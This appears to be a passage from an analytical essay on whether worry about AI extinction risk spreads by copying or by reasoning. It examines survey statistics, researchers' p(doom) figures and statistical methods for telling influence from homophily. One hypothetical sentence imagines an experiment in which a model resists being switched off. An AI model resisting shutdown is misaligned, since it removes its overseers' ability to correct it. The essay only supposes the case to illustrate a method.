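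Some shared examples aren't even good evidence of contact. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell likens a badly instructed AI to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Two people could easily think of Midas independently.

Shared mistakes vary just as much in how strongly they suggest copying. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports a median (the middle answer) from a later AI Impacts survey as the "mean". Journalists often confuse the two, so a second article with the same mistake would be only weak evidence of copying.

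An error in a paper by critics of the belief is a better marker of copying. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, list the machines that beat people at chess, Jeopardy! and Go, but call the Go program "Aleph Alpha", which is a German AI company, instead of AlphaGo. If another paper credits Aleph Alpha with the victory at Go, its author very probably took the error from this review. The author might still reject the review's main conclusion, that much of the literature is speculation.

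### "Half of AI researchers"

In the spring of 2023, several well-known writers announced that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct. The statistic comes from the 2022 survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran between 12 June and 3 August of that year. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning. Of these, 738 replied, or 17%. Each received only some of the questions, and three of the questions concerned catastrophe:

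| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | most of the 738 | 5% | 48% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% | under half |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 81 people, or half |

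The counts for the two narrower questions come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She attacks the statistic after going through the survey's dataset, and also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people who answered 10% or more.

Only the question about losing control yields exactly "half". The more general question had 149 answers with a median of 5%, so at most 74 of them could be 10% or higher, and anyone using it would have had to write "fewer than half". The answers to the two questions are also inconsistent, because extinction through losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. However, different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out that the median was close to the divide between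 5% and 10%. A few different respondents could therefore have changed the headline.

Weiss-Blatt objects that 81 people can't stand for half of all AI researchers. The main problem with generalizing to all AI researchers is that the survey covered authors at only two conferences and most of those invited did not take part. The small number matters less, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, as its *FAQ* explains, and a random 162 of the 738 people who replied give the proportion in that whole group to within about eight percentage points.

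The claim had been circulating since late 2022, according to *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), a fact-check published on 9 May. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, then gave it a much larger audience. They used it in a talk called The AI Dilemma, from which BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Harris's version. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, brought it to the readers of the New York Times on 24 March. A month later the physicist Max Tegmark used it twice in Time magazine. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared humanity's reaction to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore a comet heading for Earth. The versions differ in what they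 leave out:

| Version | Who thinks so | Outcome | Chance | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 81 of 162 respondents | extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% or more | inability to control AI |
| Harris in the talk | "50 percent of AI researchers" | extinction | 10% or more | inability to control AI |
| Harari and colleagues | half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% or more | future AI systems |
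| Harris on Twitter | "50%" | "EVERYONE DIES" | 10% | none given |
| BroBible, headline | half of AI researchers | extinction | none given | AI |
| Tegmark | half of AI researchers | extinction | 10% or more | AI |

Harris or his co-authors most likely had the survey question, or a full quotation of it, and shortened it differently on different occasions. In the talk, Harris kept the loss of control and dropped disempowerment. In the op-ed, he and his co-authors dropped the loss of control and kept the survey's own words, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A manuscript editor would conclude that neither version can come from the other alone, so these versions do not form a chain in which each writer shortened the one before.

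The op-ed contains two errors that would be good markers of copying. It applies "half" to the 700-odd people who answered any part of the survey, although the figure comes from a question that 162 people answered. It also describes them as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts selected them because they had published at conferences, regardless of where they worked. Three weeks later, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) repeated the 700 figure and the op-ed's image of an airplane whose engineers fear a crash. The article copied openly, naming and quoting the op-ed.

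It is harder to tell where Tegmark got his version. Harari and colleagues had opened with half of an airplane's engineers giving it a 10% chance of crashing, and Tegmark opened with half of all astronomers giving an asteroid a 10% chance of causing extinction, so he may well have read them. But he also linked to the survey's page. According to the summary there, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the only example. Anyone who condensed this into one sentence could end up with Tegmark's wording. AI Impacts concedes that its results are easily shortened to "risk of extinction", and that this can mislead.

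Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who copied the op-ed would write Tegmark's sentence with probability 0.6, and someone who shortened the survey page himself would write it with probability 0.2. The sentence is then three times as likely if he copied, so a reader who thought copying was 50% likely would now think it 75% likely. The ratio is far higher for a misprinted page number. An author who consults the original makes some misprint in about 1% of citations, and perhaps one in fifty of those misprints matches a particular earlier one, which is one in 5,000 citations. An author who copies a reference containing that misprint nearly always reproduces it, so the ratio is close to 5,000.

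Two opposing camps share a smaller error. Techdirt says that AI Impacts contacted "attendees" of the two conferences, but it had contacted authors, not all of whom attend. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls the respondents attendees, though it gives the 48% and the "extremely bad" wording correctly. People who publish at a conference usually attend it, so both sides could easily have made this mistake independently. Even if one had copied it from the other, they would still disagree completely about the danger.

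The history of the slogan therefore shows that people passed on a statistic and that some of them handled it carelessly, but not that they got their belief in AI risk the same way. The surveyed researchers can't have been influenced by the slogan, because it was based on their answers. Tegmark argues in the same article that a superintelligence would endanger us because it would be very competent and have goals that conflict with ours. This argument doesn't depend on how many researchers accept it. People often look for a statistic to convince others after they have made up their own minds.

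However, the slogan may have led some readers to copy the belief, since, like Coxon's most quoted sentence, it states what experts think without giving their reasons. Nobody has counted the readers who became worried from the slogan alone, and we can't infer their number from the wording of articles.

### Assumptions that nobody argues for

A premise that many authors share but none defends could also be a sign of copying. Bareis and colleagues looked for such premises in peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, got 233 results, and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and papers not mainly about the topic. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

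They found that many of the papers describe the dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or self-aware, and assume without argument that machines will reach this state. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether computation could ever produce consciousness. Many authors also switch from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence" without defining it clearly. Almost none discuss the chips, investment and political conditions that AI development depends on. One exception is a paper by Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth in intelligence.

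A shared undefended premise is better evidence of copying than a shared technical term, because someone who had worked through the argument would be more likely to notice the gap. It is much weaker evidence than a shared misprint, because people with the same training often share assumptions they have never discussed, and according to the review most of these authors are computer scientists and engineers. The review also has no comparison group. If papers on AI in medicine ignore chip supplies and leave "intelligence" undefined just as often, these omissions are common to academic papers in general and not specific to those on AI risk. Bareis and colleagues give few counts and did not set out to test for copying. They also left out blogs and books, although they note that these dominate the debate.

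Some of the best-known arguments for AI risk don't rely on the premise about consciousness. Russell, in the passage that AI Impacts showed its respondents, says that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, and Tegmark also writes that a superintelligence needn't be conscious to be dangerous. An academic who thinks the danger begins when machines become conscious has either got the argument from someone other than Russell or Tegmark or not followed it closely. This counts against the idea that the whole field faithfully repeats a few famous authors, but it doesn't rule out a looser kind of copying, in which people adopt the conclusion and supply their own reasons.

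The review also found several papers that take their forecasts from the same survey of experts, by Katja Grace and colleagues, which put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2061. Citing a survey is fine, but if its respondents were wrong, all these papers are wrong in the same direction, so an outsider shouldn't count them as separate forecasts.

### A study that could tell copying from reasoning

Nobody seems to have applied the misprint method to AI risk writing, or mapped its citations claim by claim as Greenberg did. Existing network research covers other questions, such as who works with whom. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. This matters for the diversity that Miller demands of a consensus, but it doesn't show whether people inside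 a community check one another's claims.

A better study would collect all the papers, blog posts, op-eds and interview transcripts on AI risk published since about 2014 by writers who are worried about it. It would also need two comparison groups. Skeptics of AI risk would show whether believers copy more than their opponents do. Writers on another danger that experts take seriously, such as pandemics, would show how much copying is normal when people write about a technical subject for the public.

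The researchers would have to list the errors before looking at who made them. Anyone should be able to check each error against an original, and people who read the original should rarely make it. The op-ed's "researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" might qualify. So might the claim that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe, a misreading of the median that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against. "Half of AI researchers" might not. To find out, the researchers could give the survey page to a few hundred people who had never heard of it and ask for a one-sentence summary. If a third of them wrote "half of AI researchers", the phrase would be nearly useless as a marker of copying.

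The formula R ≈ D ÷ T would also need an adjustment. It assumes that people copy a wrong reference as often as a correct one, which is reasonable for page numbers, since no page number is more attractive than another. But a shortened, frightening statistic is more attractive than an accurate one with three qualifications, so it would spread further. T would rise, and the formula would underestimate how many writers had consulted the survey. Recent texts pose a further difficulty, because two authors who have never read each other may have got the same wrong figure from the same chatbot.

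All this would measure only how people handle facts about AI risk. To learn about the belief itself, the researchers would need to find errors in a step that the argument for it depends on. Suppose an influential essay bases its case for worry on an experiment that it misreports, claiming that a model resisted being switched off when the model did not. Authors who weighed the case would have had a reason to look up the experiment, and some would have noticed the error and said so. Authors who copied the conclusion would repeat the error or leave the experiment out, and a published correction would not change how worried they were. If corrections hardly ever changed what worried authors wrote, while writers on pandemics regularly revised their views after similar corrections, the skeptics would have good evidence that copying is unusually common among people who believe in AI risk.

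## Clustered probability figures

Probability estimates are easier to compare than written arguments. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*; CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). A skeptic might well ask why people at rival companies give the same figure for something nobody can measure.

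If people copied their probability estimates of AI risk, their answers should cluster around whatever number a prominent person has published, and the cluster should grow after publication. People who talk to one another should also give more similar figures than strangers do.

Figures can cluster without any copying. Survey answers pile up on round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50%, a pattern statisticians call heaping. The wording of a question can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. People with the same evidence should also give similar figures, just as two radiologists who read the same scan often agree on the odds of a tumor without having spoken.

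### How many people would say 10% anyway

The 2023 wave of the AI Impacts survey provides a realistic spread of opinions for a rough calculation of how many answers rounding can cluster at one figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, and the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, probably from 1% to 20%.

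Opinions this lopsided are easier to handle as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On that scale 5% is −2.94, 1% is about 1.65 lower, and 20% is about 1.56 higher. These distances are nearly equal, so a bell curve fits well. A bell curve's quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from its median, so the standard deviation is the average distance, 1.60, divided by 0.674, or about 2.38. This curve implies a mean of 16%, close to the survey's 16.2%.

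Now suppose that nobody has heard anyone else's figure, and that everyone rounds to the nearest of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and so on in tens. The answer "10%" then collects every opinion between 7.5% and 15%:

share answering 10% = Φ(0.508) − Φ(0.182) = 0.694 − 0.572 = 0.122

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its middle. The full set of answers would look like this:

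| Answer written down | Opinions that round to it | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 0.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.5% to 3% | 25% |
| 5% | 3% to 7.5% | 16% |
| 10% | 7.5% to 15% | 12% |
| 20% | 15% to 25% | 9% |
| 30% or more | above 25% | 22% |

About 160 of the 1,321 would answer exactly 10%. If they had rounded only to the nearest whole percent, about 23 would have. This coarser rounding therefore makes the pile at 10% seven times as high. If people thought only in terms of 1%, 10% and 50%, the pile would grow to 29% of all answers. (The curve comes from answers that people had already rounded, so the good fit doesn't prove that they rounded in exactly this way. It shows that rounding would be enough.)

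The answer 10% is even more common among worried people. In the example, 43% of people answer 10% or more, and about 29% of those answer exactly 10%. Two worried researchers both saying 10% is therefore weak evidence of copying. If a copier would repeat the figure with probability 0.6, and a worried person who had never heard it would give it with probability 0.29, the likelihood ratio is about 2. If both had said 17%, the ratio might be in the hundreds, because hardly anyone arrives at 17% unprompted.

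To find out whether real answers cluster at 10% more than rounding explains, someone could compare the extinction question with one that has no famous figure. The same survey includes such a question, on how likely machines are to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and its median answer was also 10%. If 10% were far more common on the extinction question after adjusting for the different spread of opinions, rounding could not fully explain the clustering. The anonymized answers are public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces open-source code for working with them, so the count would not take long.

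### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 each. Of those it reached, 2,778 answered, or 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact questions. Nearly every respondent answered the general question about extremely bad outcomes and one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction:

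| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2022 and 2023 | Mean, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5%, 5% | 14%, 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5%, 5% | 15.7%, 16.2% |
| Inability to control future AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10%, 10% | 20.5%, 19.4% |
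| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | not asked, 5% | not asked, 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. In one place the paper describes the results for the three extinction questions as the share who gave "greater than 10%", but that can't be right. If 51% had given more than 10% on the question about control, its median would have been above 10%, and it was exactly 10%. The difference matters a good deal when answers are this clustered. In the rounding example, 43% of people answer 10% or more, but only 31% answer more than 10%.

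The table shows that wording affected the answers. As in 2022, the narrower question about loss of control got higher figures than the broader one about AI advances. This time there were many more answers, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Perhaps the word "control" brings a particular story to mind. The change in wording moved the median from one popular round number to the next, which makes typical opinion look twice as pessimistic.

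The general question produced a mean of 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the extinction questions, though largely the same people answered both. Its figures should be at least as high as those for extinction, because it covers every extremely bad outcome and respondents answer it on the assumption that human-level AI will exist. But the formats differed. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, for the general question, and filled in a single blank for each extinction question. Anyone who compares figures from two groups has to make sure that both answered the same question in the same format.

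### Dietterich's objection and the answer format

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the survey's overall framing, saying that many of the questions start from the point of view of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. If he is right, the questionnaire may have produced part of the cluster. A researcher who has never thought about extinction might see it mentioned in a question, assume that sensible people consider it possible, and write 5% to be on the safe side.

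Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers criticisms of its method in an AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when the extinction questions appeared. Grace also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so an influx of worried activists can't have produced the headline figure.

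This is a good defense against the charge that the wrong people took part, but a weaker one against Dietterich, because people who had barely thought about the subject are the most likely to take a cue from the question. The lowest option on Grace's scale is "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone in that position who writes 5% is improvising, perhaps after half a minute of sensible thought. Their answer adds little to the number of independent assessments, and many such people would settle on the same few round numbers without copying anybody.

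Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9% on the extinction questions. That might mean that the arguments persuaded them, that years among worried colleagues did, or that worried people think about it more. (The paper also reports that 71% of this group gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, but elsewhere it puts the group's median for that outcome at 5%. Both figures can't be correct.)

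Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found that format had a far larger effect on the public's answers. They asked college graduates about the risk of extinction in two ways. One group saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the answers in the two formats differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. A difference of that size turns 5% into roughly 1 in 15 million.

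The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, either. A person who has just read about the odds of being struck by lightning may look for a number close to those odds, just as a person given an empty percentage box looks for a whole number between 0 and 100. Still, a figure that can fall almost a million-fold when the question changes doesn't measure anything stable in the person's mind.

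Grace doubts that AI researchers are affected nearly as much. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. If 5% did stand for something tiny, the many answers of 20% or 50% would also need an explanation. She concedes that a lot of the 0% and 1% entries may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. So the percentage format probably hides large differences among people who think the risk is negligible, but it explains much less about why worried people say 10%.

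### Before and after a figure becomes famous

The slogan about half of AI researchers spread in spring 2023, between the AI Impacts surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. Comparing the two surveys is therefore a rough test of whether the slogan led more respondents to answer 10%.

There is little sign that publicity raised researchers' estimates. The medians of the repeated questions did not change, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% in the 2023 survey. That survey drew on more venues than the original two, but where Grace and colleagues checked, people from those two had very similar opinions to the rest. AI Impacts noted that the median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, long before most of the publicity.

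A small amount of copying could still have gone unnoticed, because when answers cluster at a few figures, some people can change theirs without moving the median. In the rounding example, 57% of people answer 5% or less, so 7% of all respondents could switch from there to 10% and the median would stay the same. Over the same period, the researchers did change their forecast of the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, and the whole field was exposed to them.

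Among respondents who were asked, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. These researchers are unlikely to have taken a probability of 5% or 10% from the people they consider misinformed.

AI Impacts released the results of its 2024 wave only in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and that most were academics without a company affiliation. He doesn't say which version of the question he means, and the version about control had already reached 51% in 2023, so "over half" may not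 be an increase. The respondents answered two years before Hubinger and Coxon posted, so at least they can't have been following those two.

A figure that was less popular to begin with would be a better test. Dario Amodei's 25% is a fairly good candidate because people who round to tens skip it. If the share of respondents answering exactly 25% were much higher in later waves than in 2022 or 2023, while the shares answering 20% and 30% stayed the same, that would be reasonably good evidence of copying.

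### People who know one another

The best-known figures come from a small world of people who have worked together, argued and read each other for years. Before comparing them, one has to check what each is a probability of:

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported |
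| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity | none reported |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | "doom" | shortly after human-level AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | about 80% | AI kills everyone | none reported |

The last three figures are as Alexander reports them. His own estimate is about 20%. Nate Soares is above 90% and Eliezer Yudkowsky is above 99%, but their claim is conditional. They expect everyone to die if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone who was certain of that, but thought there was a 50% chance that governments would prevent such a superintelligence from being built, would put the overall risk at 50%.

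The choice of outcome matters just as much. Christiano, who founded an alignment nonprofit after leaving OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that time. A journalist could quote either figure as his p(doom).

Probability figures can also differ because they cover different time spans. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation, but their statements are hard to compare. Coxon's most quoted sentence contains no percentage, and his "by the end of the decade" ends much sooner than Hubinger's "within the next decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 3 or 4 percentage points would fall before 2030 or so. Two people who agreed completely could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of about three.

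Hubinger and Nanda use similar phrases, "more than 10%" and "at least 10%", but both are lower limits. Someone whose real estimate is 12% or 60% could use either. Both may be using 10% to mean "far too high", in which case they share a way of speaking, as people in the field share the word "alignment".

Even after allowing for all this, estimates within the circle differ widely. Alexander and Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *AI 2027* together, yet one puts the odds of disaster at about 1 to 4 and the other at about 4 to 1, a sixteenfold difference. Amodei debated strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, in a discussion whose record runs to 62 pages. Thirteen years later, their odds differ by a factor of about 300. Some of that gap comes from the different outcomes and conditions behind their estimates, but neither estimate looks like a copy of the other.

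Much the same happened in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, in which specialists and practiced forecasters debated existential risks for months. Even the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from one in a million or less to 37%.

The insiders in the table were included because they are worried, which may explain why their figures seem to cluster, with none below 10%. Similarly, a list of people who think a house is overpriced won't include anyone who considers it a bargain, even if they all judged the price independently.

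The AI Impacts survey allows a cruder comparison between people with more and less contact. If the worry spread mainly by word of mouth inside companies, researchers in industry should give higher figures than those at universities, but in 2023 the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% for both groups. If it spread outwards from the Californian circles where the best-known worriers live, people who studied in North America might give the highest figures. Their median was 5%, the same as for people who studied in Europe, while the median for people who took their first degree in Asia was 10%. Both comparisons are rough, because most people in industry don't work at Anthropic or OpenAI, and many researchers who studied in Asia now live elsewhere. Still, the first comparison doesn't show the difference we would expect from contagion, and the second shows the opposite.

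### Squeezed into 1–10%

People can also influence one another's figures without copying a particular number. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith circulated a draft report that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Someone discussing the draft complained that people's estimates were being squeezed to between 1% and 10%. Such a figure is high enough to justify working on the problem and low enough not to sound mad, so people would have a social reason to choose it.

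The published figures would then be too close together and, among the most worried, too low. In his thread, which Zeteo reprinted, Coxon similarly accused many executives and senior researchers of expressing fear in private while they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". This pressure to conform works against the skeptics' claim because it makes people sound less frightened than they are.

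There is an innocent explanation for the range as well. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, all of which have to happen for the catastrophe to occur:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A reader who goes through Carlsmith's steps and is ten percentage points more skeptical about each one gets 1.6%. A reader who is ten points more worried about each, and certain of the last, gets nearly 13%. People who disagree mildly at every step will therefore end up roughly between 1% and 10%, even if they choose their numbers independently. But they would all have copied Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, so if he left out a route to disaster or counted a step twice, all of their figures would be off in the same direction.

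Anonymous answers can help test the social explanation, because people have no need to sound sensible on a confidential form. In the 2023 survey, about a quarter of the answers to the general extinction question seem to have been 20% or higher, and about a quarter 1% or lower. That range is much wider than the one in the complaint, but this isn't a fair test because most of the respondents were not involved in the discussion around Carlsmith's draft. A fair test would ask the same people twice, once under their own names and once anonymously.

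### The belief without the number

The well-known worriers are very unlikely to have all taken their p(doom) from a single source, because their figures run from about 20% to over 99%, and the people closest to Yudkowsky have spent years arguing with him about it. Some people may still have taken a number from a friend, but copying is a poor explanation for the figures in this debate as a whole.

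People can also copy the worry without copying a number. Suppose that nobody mentions a percentage at the lunches where the new engineer picks up her colleagues' fear. When a survey later asks her for one, she has to turn "a real possibility" into a number, and she writes 10%. A more anxious colleague who picked up the belief in the same way writes 40%. Two people who weighed the arguments and disagreed about a step could give answers just as far apart. A wide range of p(doom) values is therefore about as likely if people copied the belief as if they reasoned their way to it, so it doesn't help distinguish the two.

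People who agree on the danger but never give a number also add nothing to a cluster of figures. Christiano, for example, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), but he gave no probability.

An experiment could measure how much other people's numbers influence a respondent's own. In its next survey wave, AI Impacts could tell a random third of respondents that the median in an earlier wave was 5%, tell another third that the median on a differently worded question was 10%, and tell the rest nothing. Both statements would be true. If the first two groups' answers differed by several points, researchers would know roughly how much of a p(doom) comes from hearing someone else's. To learn about the belief behind the number, they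 would also have to ask respondents how they would explain the danger to a colleague, and when and from whom they first heard of it.

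## The timing of belief and of personal contact

If researchers did say when and from whom they first heard about AI risk, many of their histories might look like this one. In March, an engineer with no particular worries about AI joins a company where most of her colleagues are worried, and by Christmas she is worried too. It seems obvious that she got the belief from her colleagues, because they held it before she met them and she came to hold it afterward.

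The order of events shows that her belief can't have caused theirs. But homophily, a frightening new model, or a good argument from a colleague could also explain why she became worried.

We should expect contact to come before belief whether people copy or reason, because worried people are so common in the AI companies that almost anyone there who becomes worried has already met some. If this is certain for someone who copied her colleagues and 98% likely for someone who became worried because of the model, the likelihood ratio in favor of copying is 1.02. A useful study would have to compare people who met believers with similar people who did not, and it is very hard to know who is similar enough.

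### The unmeasured trait

The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that without strong assumptions, observing who knows whom and who does what is not enough to separate influence from hidden similarity. They illustrate this with a boy and his friend who both jump off a bridge. The friend's example may have inspired the boy, the two may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing.

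The proof needs only two friends. Say that Maya became worried about AI in 2019 and Tom in 2021. Each has a trait that nobody has measured, such as a willingness to follow abstract arguments to strange conclusions. The causal graph has these arrows:

- from Maya's trait to her belief in 2019
- from Tom's trait to his belief in 2021
- from both traits to the friendship, because people who are alike get on
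- perhaps from Maya's belief in 2019 to Tom's belief in 2021

The last arrow is influence, and the skeptic wants to know whether it exists. Even if it doesn't, Maya's earlier belief predicts Tom's later one. People with the trait are more likely to become worried, so Maya's worry is evidence that she has the trait. Friends tend to share the trait, so Tom is more likely to have it too, and therefore more likely to be worried in 2021.

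The middle step works only because they are friends. If they were strangers picked at random, we could infer nothing about his trait from hers. Statisticians call the friendship a collider because two arrows run into it. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value makes its causes correlated. Ogburn (2017) points out in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* that anyone who studies pairs of friends is doing this.

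An example with invented numbers shows how much worry about AI can cluster among friends even if they don't influence each other. Suppose half of all people have a trait, and 60% of them become worried about AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that in four out of five friendships, both people have the trait or both lack it. Someone with a worried friend then has a 46% chance of becoming worried, compared with 29% for someone with an unworried friend, so a survey would find about twice the odds of worry among people with a worried friend.

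Adjusting for what both people believed at the start doesn't rule out a shared cause. Ogburn describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have recently forced both to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does too by the end of the year. Their weights in September don't reflect the injuries, so even after adjusting for those weights, Lee's gain would look like an effect of Pat's. Similarly, two students with a taste for strange conclusions could be equally unworried about AI in 2018, then become worried after reading the same book two years apart. The later reader would seem to have copied the earlier one.

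In a 2007 study of whether obesity spreads among friends, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler looked at people who named a friend who didn't name them back. Similarity ought to be mutual, so if the friend's weight predicts the namer's better than the reverse, that suggests influence. For AI risk, the equivalent would be to test whether unknown researchers come to agree with the famous ones they look up to. But Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had a hidden trait and no influence on one another. The asymmetry pointed towards influence in about 77% of the runs, although with no influence it should have done so in only half.

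Researchers can break the link by measuring the right part of the trait. If they knew who was willing to follow strange arguments, they could compare Tom only with other people who are. Without any influence from Maya, he would then have a 60% chance of becoming worried whether or not she was, so any remaining difference would be due to influence. They could also measure whatever connects the trait to the friendship. For example, if people like Maya and Tom meet only through a philosophy club, researchers could compare members with other members. But they can't determine from the data alone whether they have measured the right thing, so they have to know the subject well enough to judge.

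The same confusion can mislead people who favor homophily as an explanation. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, everyone made an initial choice by coin flip and then repeatedly copied random friends. Because friends tended to belong to the same social type, one choice became associated with one type, though the types had no effect on anyone's choice. So if a survey found that philosophers worry more about AI than engineers do, philosophy might have made them receptive, or they might have copied other philosophers.

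### Tetracycline and Yahoo! Go

A study of doctors shows how long such a mistake can last. In the mid-1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel investigated how doctors in four small Illinois cities adopted a new antibiotic, tetracycline. They asked the doctors which colleagues they talked to about medicine, and used prescription records to find out when each had first prescribed the drug. Doctors who had already adopted it seemed to influence their colleagues to do the same, and the study became a standard example of social contagion.

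In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) examined what else had reached the doctors in those months. The first manufacturer, Lederle, had budgeted for two mailings a week to every physician in the United States, and its salesmen also visited them. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three medical magazines and reanalyzed the records of 121 doctors over 17 months, using four measures of contact with colleagues who had adopted the drug. When they left advertising out of the analysis, contagion was statistically significant on all four measures, and the greatest possible exposure to such colleagues raised the odds of adoption two- to threefold. When they included advertising, contagion was not significant on any measure.

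The doctors may still have influenced one another. The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month, and Lederle's advertising rose along with the number of adopters. Its correlation with the four measures of contact ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, which is too high for data on 121 doctors to separate the two effects cleanly. Van den Bulte and Lilien also warn that colleagues may have mattered at a later stage, when doctors already knew of the drug and were deciding what to think of it. Among 87 adopters who listed their sources of information, 52% named a salesman as the first source and 5% as the last, while 10% named a colleague as the first and 28% as the last. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* studied another drug and found that contagion among doctors in Manhattan persisted after controlling for marketing.

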